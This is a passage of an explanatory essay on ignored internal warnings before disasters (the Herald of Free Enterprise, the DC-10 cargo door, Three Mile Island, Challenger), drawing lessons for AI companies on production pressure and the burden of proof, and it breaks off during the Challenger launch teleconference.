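# Ignored internal warnings before technological disasters, and their lessons for AI developers

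## What counts as an ignored warning, and the steps at which one can fail

Before many technological disasters, someone inside the organization warned of the danger, but the activity went ahead. On 6 March 1987, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water ran onto the car deck and the ship capsized, killing 193 people (UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, 1987). Captains at the company had earlier asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were open, but managers had turned them down.

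Researchers disagree about whether this happens because managers knowingly trade safety for money or because competent people, following routine rules, end up approving something dangerous. The dispute now matters for AI companies. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that these companies face the same pressures that preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Their title borrows the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases can show how organizations drift from safety standards but not how often that drift ends in failure.

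### What an internal warning is

An internal warning is a statement by someone inside an organization or its contractors, made before the event, that a specific danger exists.

A warning must be specific, so general worry does not count. An employee who says that the company is cutting corners and somebody will get hurt may well be right, but a manager could agree and still not know what to stop. The manager would have something to check and fix if the employee said that a ferry could sail with its doors open without anyone on the bridge knowing.

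Complaints from outsiders are separate from internal warnings. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the sociologist Barry Turner compared public inquiries into three disasters and listed neglect of outside complaints as a common cause in its own right. Outsiders often see a problem early, but no one is obliged to listen to them. In 1998 the insurer State Farm detected the first signs that Firestone tires were blowing out on Ford Explorers. Ford reacted only after 500 injuries and roughly 150 deaths, according to *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (Paté-Cornell, 2004). This was partly because Ford's warranty covered the car and Firestone's covered the tires, so neither company saw all the data. A contractor's engineer counts as an insider, because the organization is paying for that engineer's judgment on the matter in question.

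Requiring the statement to come before the event guards against hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows it. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat the best-known experiment on the bias, from 1975. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of its report on the 2001 attacks, quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear". Before the event, she wrote, it is obscure and could mean several things. An odd instrument reading that looks ominous to an investigator is therefore not a warning unless somebody saw the danger in it beforehand and said so.

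### The five steps

A warning prevents a disaster only if it gets through five steps: someone notices the danger, puts it into words and passes it up; a person with authority weighs it; and someone acts. A hypothetical forty-year-old dam with water seeping out at its foot can show a failure at each step. Clear seepage is common, but cloudy seepage is alarming because it means the water is carrying soil out from inside the dam.

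1. Noticing. The caretaker walks past the wet patch every morning, takes it for rain and never sees that the water has turned cloudy.
2. Putting it into words. An inspector sees the cloudy water and feels uneasy, but the inspection form has only a box marked "seepage". The inspector ticks it, as in every previous year.
3. Passing it up. The inspector writes a clear memo: the dam is eroding from within and could fail at high water. The area manager has to fit twelve dams onto one page for head office and leaves the memo out.
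4. Weighing. The memo reaches the chief engineer, the only person who can order the reservoir lowered. The chief engineer recalls that the dam has stood for forty winters and turns to the next item.
5. Acting. The chief engineer gives the order. The outlet valve turns out to have rusted shut, its repair goes into next year's budget, and the spring flood comes first.

The area manager who does not pass on the memo is an example of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Division of labour and hierarchy keep information from the people who decide, without anyone meaning to hide it.

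Other researchers have divided the path in similar ways. *The life cycle of weak signals related to safety* (Brizon and Wybo, 2009) describes four barriers between a faint sign of danger and a decision: detection, interpretation, transmission and priority setting. The sequence ends at the decision, so it would leave out the rusted valve. Paté-Cornell, a Stanford engineer who studies risk, also covers the response. She asks who learns of a signal, who can block it, whether the decision maker hears it, and how long the response takes to carry out. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) instead sorts the failures by cause, into blind spots, denial of risk and structural impediments. Roughly, a blind spot stops a warning at the noticing step, denial stops it at the weighing step, and a structural impediment can block either its passage upward or the response.

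*Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) collected cockpit voice transcripts from 172 aircraft accidents between 1962 and 2018, and found that crew members spoke up about hazards in all but two. This is the best direct evidence against the idea that most warnings fail early because people are afraid to speak. Coders marked every remark in which a crew member raised a hazard, then scored how colleagues responded within the next three turns of conversation.

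In 33 accidents the crew listened poorly more than once. Before Kalitta 808 stalled and crashed, the flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed, but the rest of the crew were looking for a strobe light and did not respond. In 82 other accidents the coders found only effective listening. On one of those flights, USAF 27, the co-pilot remarked on the number of birds and the captain agreed, but the crew could not react in time, and 24 people died.

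The coders counted an accident as one in which the crew spoke up if the transcript contained even one remark raising a concern, and they scored spoken agreement with the concern as a favourable response even without immediate action. Noort and colleagues also left out normal flights and close calls, so their data cannot show how often speaking up saved the aircraft. And pilots have a strong motive to speak, because their own lives are at risk. An office worker deciding whether to write a memo about a danger to strangers, months away, has less to fear from silence. Still, the study makes it hard to assume that nobody spoke up before a disaster.

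### The decision to stop or continue

Suppose the memo about the dam has reached the chief engineer, and the valve works. Lowering the reservoir for the year means selling less electricity, at a cost of £2 million. A collapse would cost £1 billion. A simple rule covers the choice: stop if the probability of disaster times the loss exceeds the cost of stopping. With *p* for the probability, *L* for the loss and *C* for the cost, that is

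*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

The rule is old in weather forecasting, where it might be used to decide whether to treat a road that could ice over. The paper *Predictability and economic value* traces the rule to work by Ångström in 1922.

For the dam, *C*/*L* is 2 million divided by 1 billion, or 1 in 500. If the dam's chance of failing this year is higher than that, the chief engineer should lower the water. Now suppose the inspector and the area manager agree about both sums of money, but their estimates of the probability differ by a factor of a hundred.

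| Estimate from | Chance of failure this year | Expected loss | Cost of lowering | What the rule implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | 1 in 100 | £10 million | £2 million | Lower the reservoir |
| Area manager | 1 in 10,000 | £100,000 | £2 million | Leave it full |

The answer reverses. The dam's forty winters without a collapse do little to show that the area manager is right, because a dam with a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year would still have about a two-in-three chance of surviving that long.

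A warning that is probably wrong can still justify stopping if the possible loss is large enough. Suppose the chief engineer thinks the inspector's figure has a one in five chance of being correct, and the area manager's has four in five. The expected loss is then 0.2 × £10 million plus 0.8 × £100,000, or £2.08 million, which is slightly more than the cost of lowering the water.

It can also justify paying for more information. Suppose the chief engineer thinks the two estimates are equally likely. Without more information, the engineer should lower the reservoir, which costs £2 million. A survey that showed which estimate was correct would reduce the expected cost to £1.05 million, because half the time the water could stay up at an expected loss of only £100,000. The survey is therefore worth up to £950,000, if there is time to do it.

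People can disagree about a risk because they count different things as warnings. In 1990 Paté-Cornell and her student Paul Fischbeck, working with NASA funding, estimated the chance that failed heat-shield tiles would destroy a space shuttle at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. They used poorly bonded tiles as their sign of trouble. NASA thought the figure was too high and had a contractor redo the analysis. The contractor counted only tiles that had come off in flight, found one in 68 flights, and estimated the risk at 1 in 3,000. Then two more tiles came off, and the estimate went back to about 1 in 1,000. Paté-Cornell tells this story in defense of her own work, but she makes a good point that one lost tile is too few to support a rate.

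The rule puts a price on deaths, assumes that stopping removes the danger, and minimizes average cost over many decisions. Minimizing the average suits a highway department better than a town below a single dam. The rule is mainly useful for separating the things people may be disagreeing about.

It also helps to explain production pressure, the influence of schedule, cost and competition on safety decisions. The £2 million is a certain expense that comes out of this year's budget and that a named manager must answer for, while the billion-pound loss will probably never happen, and if it does, much of it will fall on people downstream. That difference can influence a manager who never consciously decides to risk anyone's life.

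Barkett and colleagues write that production pressure gradually shifts the burden of proof onto those who argue for caution. The burden of proof determines whether an activity must be shown safe before it goes ahead, or shown unsafe before it is stopped. Nobody can prove either figure for the dam, 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and in a dispute this wide the burden of proof decides the outcome. On the same evidence, the reservoir is lowered if the area manager has to show that the dam is safe, and stays full if the inspector has to show that it is unsafe.

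Near misses, events that could have ended in disaster but did not, might narrow the dispute. In one, the crew of Air Canada 759 had lined up to land on a taxiway where four aircraft were standing. They asked about lights on the runway, and the controller assured them that it was clear. The controller told the crew to abort the landing only after a pilot on the ground pointed out where the plane was heading. Such an event is evidence that a disaster can happen, but it can also be read as evidence that the safeguards work.

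A manager would also want to know the base rate, the share of all warnings of a given kind that turn out to be right. An inspector's memo about cloudy seepage deserves much more attention if one such memo in three has preceded real erosion than if one in three thousand has. Histories of disasters cannot supply this number, because they leave out false alarms and warnings that worked. In one example of a warning that worked, Paté-Cornell's students found that maintenance errors at a major airline occasionally let the flaps and slats on one wing drop in flight, though apparently not yet at a critical moment. They calculated the chance of an accident, the airline changed its maintenance procedure, and no crash followed that would have led to an inquiry.

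### Ignored, or considered and rejected

A manager who hears a warning and carries on has not necessarily ignored it. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) presents a scheme, developed from flight-deck conversations, for coding how people respond to safety concerns. Listening, in this scheme, means engaging with the concern: doing what the speaker asks, declining to do it, asking questions, or adding to the group's understanding of the problem. Dismissing the concern, which includes staying silent, does not count as listening, and neither does token listening, where the listener agrees aloud and then does something else. Reasonable disagreement is therefore a form of listening, and sometimes the correct one, because some warnings are mistaken.

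By the same standard, an organization considered and rejected a warning if someone with authority engaged with the particular danger and had a reason for going ahead that others could check. Otherwise it ignored the warning, even if someone replied. Some of the managers who saw the ferry captains' request for a door light answered with sarcasm, which counts as ignoring it.

A single warning can be both rejected and lost. After the 1990 tile study, NASA raised the technicians' pay and used the study's map of critical tiles to plan inspections. But managers at Johnson Space Center, who set the maintenance procedures, concluded that the study did not justify changing them. That counts as a rejection, whether or not they were right. NASA also lost the report, and had to ask Paté-Cornell for a copy on 2 February 2003, the day after the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth.

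Neither proper procedure nor a bad outcome shows whether a warning was ignored or carefully rejected. In all three of their historical cases, Barkett and colleagues write, people raised concerns through the proper channels and the organization overruled them through the proper processes, without giving the dissent due weight. A disaster can also follow a careful rejection. If the area manager's figure of 1 in 10,000 is exactly right, leaving the reservoir full is the correct decision under the rule, but about one in 10,000 such dams will still collapse that year.

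This distinction is also hard to make in practice. In the study by Pandolfo and colleagues, trained coders worked from transcripts of what people said and agreed well overall, but declining, dismissing and token listening were among the categories on which their counts differed most. An investigator working from a memo, a meeting agenda and the memories of people who now know the outcome has much less evidence.

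## Memos before the DC-10 crash and Three Mile Island, 1972 to 1979

A DC-10 airliner crashed outside Paris in 1974, and a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979. In both cases, engineers had described the failure in writing more than a year earlier. Managers read the warnings, and nobody showed that the danger was not real. Lawsuits and inquiries after the accidents made internal memos public, so we can trace each warning from person to person.

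### The DC-10's cargo door and floor

On 12 June 1972, American Airlines Flight 96 lost its rear cargo door at 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor fell into the hold. The captain, Bryce McCormick, had no rudder and little control over the rest of the tail. He had worried months earlier that the DC-10 had no manual backup for its hydraulic controls, and had spent hours in a simulator learning to steer the aircraft with its engines, according to Air & Space's *A Tale of Two DC-10s*. He landed at Detroit with all 67 people alive. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Explosive decompression, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973), lists 11 minor injuries.

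The DC-10's cargo door opened outwards, so the air inside the aircraft pushed against it in flight. An electric motor turned hooks around spools on the door frame. The pressure held the hooks shut if they had turned far enough, but tended to force them open if they had stopped short. To guard against this, a cargo handler pulled down an outside handle, which slid lockpins into place and closed a small vent door. If the hooks were in the wrong position, the pins were supposed to jam and stop the handle from moving, leaving the vent open so that the aircraft could not pressurize.

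The lock was weak because the metal tube carrying the pins could bend. In a service bulletin to airlines, the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas (1972), acknowledged that closing the vent door without the pins engaged was "within the capability of the cargo handlers". The bent tube would then touch a switch and turn off the cockpit warning light, so a strong handler could make an unlocked door look locked to everybody.

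Losing the cargo door brought down the aircraft because the cabin floor collapsed. When the door came off, the air in the hold rushed out while the cabin above stayed at full pressure, and the vents between them were too small to even out the difference. The pressure broke the floor downwards, which jammed or snapped the tail control cables running through its beams.

Engineers had seen this failure in July 1970, before the DC-10 carried passengers. The door blew off during a ground test, and the floor collapsed. Inspectors from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, knew about the test and ordered a correction, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*.

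### Applegate's memo

Convair, a division of General Dynamics, built the fuselage and its doors under contract to McDonnell Douglas. On 27 June 1972, fifteen days after Windsor, Convair's director of product engineering, Dan Applegate, wrote to J.B. Hurt, who ran its DC-10 support program. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009) recounts that Applegate said successive changes had made the door less and less safe, and dismissed McDonnell Douglas's repairs as "Bandaid fixes". He argued that even a perfect door would not be enough, because a bomb or a mid-air collision could also depressurize the hold and collapse the floor. According to MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*, he thought it "inevitable" that DC-10 cargo doors would come open over the next 20 years, and expected this to usually destroy the aircraft. He wanted Convair's most senior managers to persuade McDonnell Douglas to change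 the floor.

Few internal warnings are this specific. But Wikipedia's *Dan Applegate* shows that Applegate's memo to a manager at Convair, a subcontractor, began with the company's own legal liability and only then turned to the defects. He probably thought liability was the argument most likely to get attention, but starting with it also invited an answer about liability.

In his reply, Hurt accepted both the facts and the concern. But he pointed out that Convair had not objected when McDonnell Douglas chose the floor design, although its contract required it to speak up about designs it considered unsafe. If Convair objected now, McDonnell Douglas might make it pay for much of the change. Hurt called this an "interesting legal and moral problem" and advised his colleagues to assume that any conversation with McDonnell Douglas could leave Convair paying for the change. Convair's senior managers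 decided not to raise the matter. According to Design News, they reasoned that McDonnell Douglas must already know about the problem.

They were largely right about that. The NTSB had adopted two recommendations on 23 June, four days before Applegate wrote, and sent them to the FAA on 6 July as *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972). The NTSB asked for a lock that nobody could close with the pins out of place, and for a way to protect the floor from a sudden loss of pressure. McDonnell Douglas's own bulletin on the bending tube was dated 3 July. Within a month of Windsor, everyone with the power to change the aircraft knew about the problems with both the door and the floor.

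A letter from Convair would still have put on record that the company that built the door did not trust the repair, and McDonnell Douglas's lawyers would have understood how it could be used against their company in court. It is much less certain that the letter would have led to a change in the floor, since the NTSB had publicly asked for one without success. Applegate's memo became famous because it was right, but the decision that mattered more was made outside Convair.

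Convair's managers also did not judge the danger tolerable, and Hurt agreed that it was not. Their only argument about safety was that McDonnell Douglas already knew about the danger and would deal with it. They could easily have checked this by asking McDonnell Douglas, but asking might have cost them money.

### From Windsor to Paris

FAA staff drafted an airworthiness directive, an order that airlines must obey. Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* reported that McDonnell Douglas opposed it. FAA head John Shaffer then reached what people later called a gentleman's agreement with Jackson McGowen, who ran the company's aircraft division. McDonnell Douglas would issue service bulletins, which carry no legal force, and the FAA would withhold its directive.

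One bulletin, marked as an alert, told airlines to cut a one-inch window so that a handler could check a lockpin by eye. The bulletin that would have stopped handlers from forcing the door was not marked as an alert. None of the bulletins called for strengthening or venting the floor.

The FAA and McDonnell Douglas had commercial reasons to avoid a public order. Three manufacturers were competing to sell wide-body jets in a market that many people thought too small for three, and a known door problem would have made an airliner harder to sell. The FAA describes this competition in its account of the crash. But the evidence that money drove the decision is circumstantial. Time noted that McDonnell Douglas was highly profitable, and that executives elsewhere in the industry found it inconceivable that the company would risk its reputation by cutting corners.

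McDonnell Douglas called Windsor an isolated incident, which was easy to believe because the aircraft had landed despite losing a door and part of its floor. But it landed partly because McCormick had rehearsed for such an emergency and the seats above the hole carried less weight than they would have on a fuller flight.

On 3 March 1974, Turkish Airlines Flight 981 left Paris for London. Many of its passengers had switched airlines because of a strike at British Airways. McDonnell Douglas's records showed that workers had made all the changes in the bulletins, but the plate that would have stopped a handler from forcing the door was missing. The handler at Orly airport closed the door and noticed nothing odd. Investigators later tested a similar door with the same faulty adjustments and found that closing it took no unusual force. The handler had not been taught what the little window was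 for, and he could not read the notices beside it, which were in English and French.

The door came off at about 11,000 feet. The floor gave way, six passengers fell out with their seats, and the cables to the elevators snapped. The aircraft hit a forest 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people on board. Three days after the crash, the FAA made the 1972 bulletins compulsory (NTSB, 1974). It later required vents in the floor as well. The French commission of inquiry concluded that the Windsor accident had already exposed all these risks, and that regulators should issue binding directives for serious dangers "whatever the financial repercussions".

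A directive in 1972 might not have prevented the crash alone. The Turkish Airlines aircraft lacked a part that its records listed as installed, and an order to fit the part could have led to the same false entry. As Applegate argued, vents in the floor would have worked whatever the condition of the door.

### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

Babcock & Wilcox built the reactors at Three Mile Island and at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In these reactors, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with steam above it, keeps the pressure steady. If the pressure climbs too high, a relief valve above the tank opens briefly and then closes. Operators had no gauge for the water level around the core, so they judged it from the water level in the pressurizer.

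On 24 September 1977 the relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open. Steam escaped, the pressure dropped, and water elsewhere in the system began to boil. The steam bubbles pushed water into the pressurizer, so its water-level gauge rose while the reactor was losing water.

Emergency pumps had started automatically to replace the loss. The operators saw the high water level, concluded the system had too much water, and cut the pumps back. They had learned in training to fear letting the pressurizer fill completely, which engineers call "going solid", because without a cushion of steam a small change can raise the pressure sharply. No damage followed. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and after about 20 minutes someone shut a second valve and stopped the leak.

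This event was central to the findings of the commission that President Carter appointed after Three Mile Island, led by the mathematician John Kemeny. In its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the Kemeny Commission concluded that Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had disregarded several warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such an event.

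### How the request stalled at Babcock & Wilcox

Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox who had looked into the Davis-Besse event, wrote to seven colleagues on 1 November 1977. He suggested that "perhaps we are not giving our customers enough guidance" on the emergency pumps. He proposed that once the pumps had started automatically, operators should leave them on until the pressure had recovered and was rising, and he asked for his colleagues' thoughts. One of them, Frank Walters, replied that the operators had done what their training told them to do, which was true and was the reason Kelly had written the memo.

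Kelly took the problem to Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling. Dunn was far blunter, telling the head of licensing, Jim Taylor, on 9 February 1978 that at full power the same sequence would quite possibly, perhaps probably, have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He asked for new instructions to be sent to every plant. A week later, after talking to the staff who dealt with customers, he refined his proposal so that operators could stop the pumps once the water was at least 50°F below its boiling point at that pressure. They could check this with the instruments they had, without relying on the pressurizer gauge.

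The instructions had to go out through Nuclear Service, the department that wrote to the plants. Donald Hallman, a manager there, had a reasonable concern that if the pumps kept running, the pressurizer might fill and send water surging through valves and pipes meant for steam. On 3 August 1978, nearly six months after Dunn's memos, he wrote to Bruce Karrasch, whose group settled technical matters that crossed departments, to ask whether this could damage the plant. In the same memo he acknowledged that the plants had received nothing so far, and that the existing policy could leave a core uncovered.

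Karrasch thought the question was routine and passed it to his staff, but nobody gave Hallman an answer that he could send to the plants. Karrasch had not hidden anything and Hallman had not dismissed anything, but each could believe that someone else was handling the matter. This was a small example of the structural secrecy that Vaughan later described at NASA.

An NRC official also pointed out in January 1978 that operators could be misled in this way, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, sent Babcock & Wilcox his own analysis of how the gauge could rise while pressure fell. The power company that ran Three Mile Island received none of these analyses. The Kemeny Commission found serious communication failures within and among the companies involved, and a similar problem at the NRC.

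The relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open at four in the morning on 28 March 1979, with the reactor near full power. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. The emergency pumps came on two minutes later. When the operators saw the pressurizer level rise, they cut the pumps back, as the operators at Davis-Besse had done. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The containment building held most of the radioactive material, and the Kemeny Commission expected the radiation to have a negligible effect on public health. The commission also concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the pumps running. Early in April the NRC ordered plants of this design to leave them running, with the same 50-degree margin that Dunn had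 proposed.

There is little sign that money caused this delay. A letter to customers costs almost nothing, and Babcock & Wilcox had good reason to want its reactors intact. But nobody at the company had to decide by a certain date. Because the old instructions stayed in force in the meantime, Dunn had to prove the new rule safe when Hallman questioned it, while nobody had to prove the same of the old one. The case fits the view that competent people can let a danger persist by following routine, whereas Hurt's reply at Convair fits the view that managers trade safety for money.

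### Aberfan and the incubation period

Turner's *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) gave researchers the term "incubation period" for the years before such accidents. During this period, events that contradict people's beliefs about a hazard accumulate, but people miss or misread them until a trigger makes the truth obvious. Turner based the idea partly on the disaster at Aberfan in Wales. On 21 October 1966, a heap of National Coal Board waste slid down a hillside onto the village and its junior school, killing 144 people, 116 of them children, according to the University of Reading.

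There were warning signs for decades before the Aberfan disaster. A heap at Cilfynydd, some five miles away, slid in 1939 after heavy rain, and the Aberfan tribunal spent almost 100 pages on earlier slides, according to the American Geophysical Union (2016). In June 1963 an engineer wrote that the slurry above the school was so wet and the slope so steep that it "could not possibly stay in position" in winter or heavy rain, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The political scientist Iain McLean describes a complaint from the local council about danger from slurry "at the rear of the Pantglas Schools". These complaints came from outside the Coal Board, so they were not internal warnings.

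Turner noticed that fixing a smaller problem can stop people from looking for a larger one. Residents at Aberfan worried mostly about the fine, wet slurry. The Coal Board eased the tension by agreeing to stop tipping it, but kept adding coarser waste to the heap, which sat over a spring. Similarly, adding a window and some decals to the DC-10's door made it easier to leave the floor unchanged.

The incubation period fits Babcock & Wilcox well. Kelly, Dunn, Hallman, the NRC and the Tennessee Valley Authority each had some of the relevant facts, but the operators who needed them had none. The concept fits Convair less well. The years between the 1970 ground test and the Paris crash resemble an incubation period, but Hurt understood the danger and was concerned with who would pay to fix it.

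### Perrow's argument that warnings stand out only afterwards

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a more pessimistic lesson from Three Mile Island in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see. Some are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads quickly to the next, with no time to stop and think. In a system that is both, small failures will eventually combine into a serious accident, however careful people are. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. On this view, warnings offer little protection because a large organization produces so many, and the one that mattered becomes obvious only after the accident.

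In Perrow's account of the Three Mile Island control room, more than a hundred alarms went off early in the accident. Someone had left two valves shut on the backup water supply to the steam generators, and eight minutes passed before an operator found them. The operators trusted a gauge that gave a misleading reading, and they had only minutes before the flow from the pumps mattered.

His argument is weaker for the engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, who had more than a year, because people can foresee one step in an accident without foreseeing the whole combination of failures. Dunn did not foresee the shut valves or the misleading light, but he described a leak, falling pressure, a rising gauge and an operator who turns off the pumps. His rule would have protected the core whatever had started the leak.

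The claim about noise is harder to judge without knowing how often engineers wrote memos as alarming as Dunn's. But Dunn was warning about a sequence that had already happened at a plant with the same kind of reactor, and engineers in three organizations had recognized the problem independently. Hallman had also singled out the warning and restated the possible consequence in his own memo nearly eight months before the accident.

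Perrow could cite Hallman's objection as proof that in a complex system a remedy for one danger may create another. Hallman did have to weigh two dangers, but the danger to the reactor core that Dunn raised was more serious than the pipe damage and possible jump in pressure that Hallman asked about. Babcock & Wilcox could have told its customers to keep the pumps running while Karrasch's group studied the pipes.

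## Challenger, 1986: the launch decision and the rival explanations of it

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers had argued that the weather was too cold to fly. Their company's managers at first agreed, then changed their minds. Unlike the managers who read the memos about the DC-10 and the Babcock & Wilcox reactors, the people who heard this warning had to answer it within hours, and most of them later testified about what they had said. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) concluded that a faulty joint had destroyed the shuttle and that the decision to launch was flawed. People still disagree about why NASA made it.

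### The joint and its O-rings

Two solid-fuel boosters lifted the shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them in segments and sent these by rail to the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where crews stacked them. The connections made there were called field joints, and each booster had three. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised Thiokol's work.

At each field joint, the rim of the upper segment slotted into a groove in the rim of the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to keep the burning gas inside, and a layer of putty shielded them from the heat. When the motor ignited, the rising pressure was supposed to push the first ring, the primary, into the gap between the metal surfaces. The secondary ring was there in case the primary failed.

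The same pressure also pulled the joint open. The thin walls of the booster bulged more than the stiff joint between them, so the two rims bent apart. Roger Boisjoly, a senior Thiokol engineer who had worked on the joints since 1981, put the widening at 0.042 inches in *Ethical Decisions*. The rubber ring had to spring outwards fast enough to follow the moving metal, but cold rubber is stiff. Boisjoly later compared sealing the joint with a cold ring to pushing a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack.

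The two rings were also less independent than they looked. Thiokol told Marshall in August 1985 that the secondary ring would seal if it was needed within the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, but that it was less likely to seal after that and unlikely to after 330 milliseconds. If the primary ring was slow to seal and then failed, it could therefore be too late for the secondary to replace it.

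The earliest objections came from inside NASA. After a 1977 test showed the joint opening, Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, said that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed, warning of "catastrophic failure" and calling Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either. Thiokol defended its design, and Marshall's managers sided with the company. They had some reason to, since the full-scale test firings had produced no leaks and Thiokol knew more about solid rockets than Marshall did.

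In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning a single failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA headquarters then waived its own rule requiring a backup. Many managers still believed that the secondary ring would work in all but the rarest cases.

### Damage on earlier flights

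The designers expected that hot gas would never touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one. Engineers called this "erosion" and used "blow-by" for the more alarming case, in which gas got past a ring before the ring sealed.

When erosion returned in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that it could reach at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still hold. Based on that margin of about 5 percent, Marshall recommended flying the next mission and accepting some erosion. A later test raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches.

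Part of the damage came from a safety check. Before each launch, crews pumped gas between the two rings to test the seal. The new putty NASA began using in 1983 could hide a bad ring at low test pressure, so engineers raised the pressure, which blew holes in the putty. During launch, those holes directed jets of hot gas at the primary ring. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in a field joint, but six of the next 15 did, all of them after the test pressure on those joints went up. Engineers at both organizations knew that the higher pressure contributed to the damage, but judged that a reliable test was worth that risk.

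The flight of January 1985 took off with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest yet. Boisjoly inspected the boosters afterwards and found grease between the rings that was "jet black" with soot. In one joint, the blackened grease extended along an arc of 110 degrees. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made blow-by more likely and that the condition was undesirable but acceptable. Its analysis filled 18 pages, but the version that reached the final review at NASA headquarters was one page long and did not mention temperature.

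The next alarming failure came on a warm launch, in April 1985. At 75°F, the primary O-ring in a booster's nozzle joint never sealed, and gas burned into the secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, then imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had fixed the problem or justified continuing. He waived it for every flight up to and including Challenger's, six in all.

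This nozzle damage prompted Boisjoly's memo of 31 July 1985 to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He wrote that the company had wrongly accepted flying "without fear of failure" while it looked for a solution. If the same damage occurred in a field joint, he warned, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order-loss of human life". He asked Lund to set up a team to fix the joint, with the field joints as its first priority.

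The memo identified the part, how it would fail and the consequence, and it went to Lund, who had the authority to act. He set up a task force in August, but it had only five full-time engineers in a company of 2,500, according to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of Marshall. In October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager who worked with the team, opened a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that the task force was "constantly being delayed by every possible means".

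The engineers were not asking to stop flying, however. In August, Thiokol and Marshall had told NASA headquarters that it was safe to continue while work on the joint sped up. In December, Allan McDonald, who ran the booster motor project at Thiokol, asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. The request had started with Brian Russell, a member of the task force. When the Rogers Commission asked Russell why he wanted to close a problem he was still trying to fix, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

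### The teleconference of 27 January

Crosswinds forced NASA to postpone the launch on 27 January, and forecasters expected the next morning to be far below freezing. In Utah, Ebeling gathered his engineers, who were adamant that such cold was outside anything they had tested or flown. He phoned McDonald, who was in Florida for the launch. McDonald asked for charts and a recommended minimum temperature, and said the decision should be an engineering one, not a program management one.

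On a first call at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon to launch. Judson Lovingood, the deputy head of Marshall's shuttle office, took this as a recommendation to delay. He thought someone should tell Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle program from Houston. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed an answer, and chose not to tell Aldrich.

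The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah, Alabama and Florida by voice only. Participants read from faxed charts, some handwritten. Boisjoly and his colleagues argued that cold would make the rings harder and the grease thicker, so the primary ring would take longer to seal the joint, which by then might have opened too far for the secondary to seal it. They cited the soot from January 1985 and bench tests of how quickly a ring followed metal moving away from it. The ring stayed in contact at 100°F and lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

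Somebody on the call objected that a flight at 75°F in October 1985 had also shown soot. Boisjoly replied that he had inspected both sets of hardware and that the cold flight was much worse. Asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not. He knew only that the cold was "away from goodness", and had been trying to get more data since October.

Lund then presented Thiokol's conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F, their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Mulloy asked for the view of Joseph Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the boosters, who said he could not recommend a launch either.

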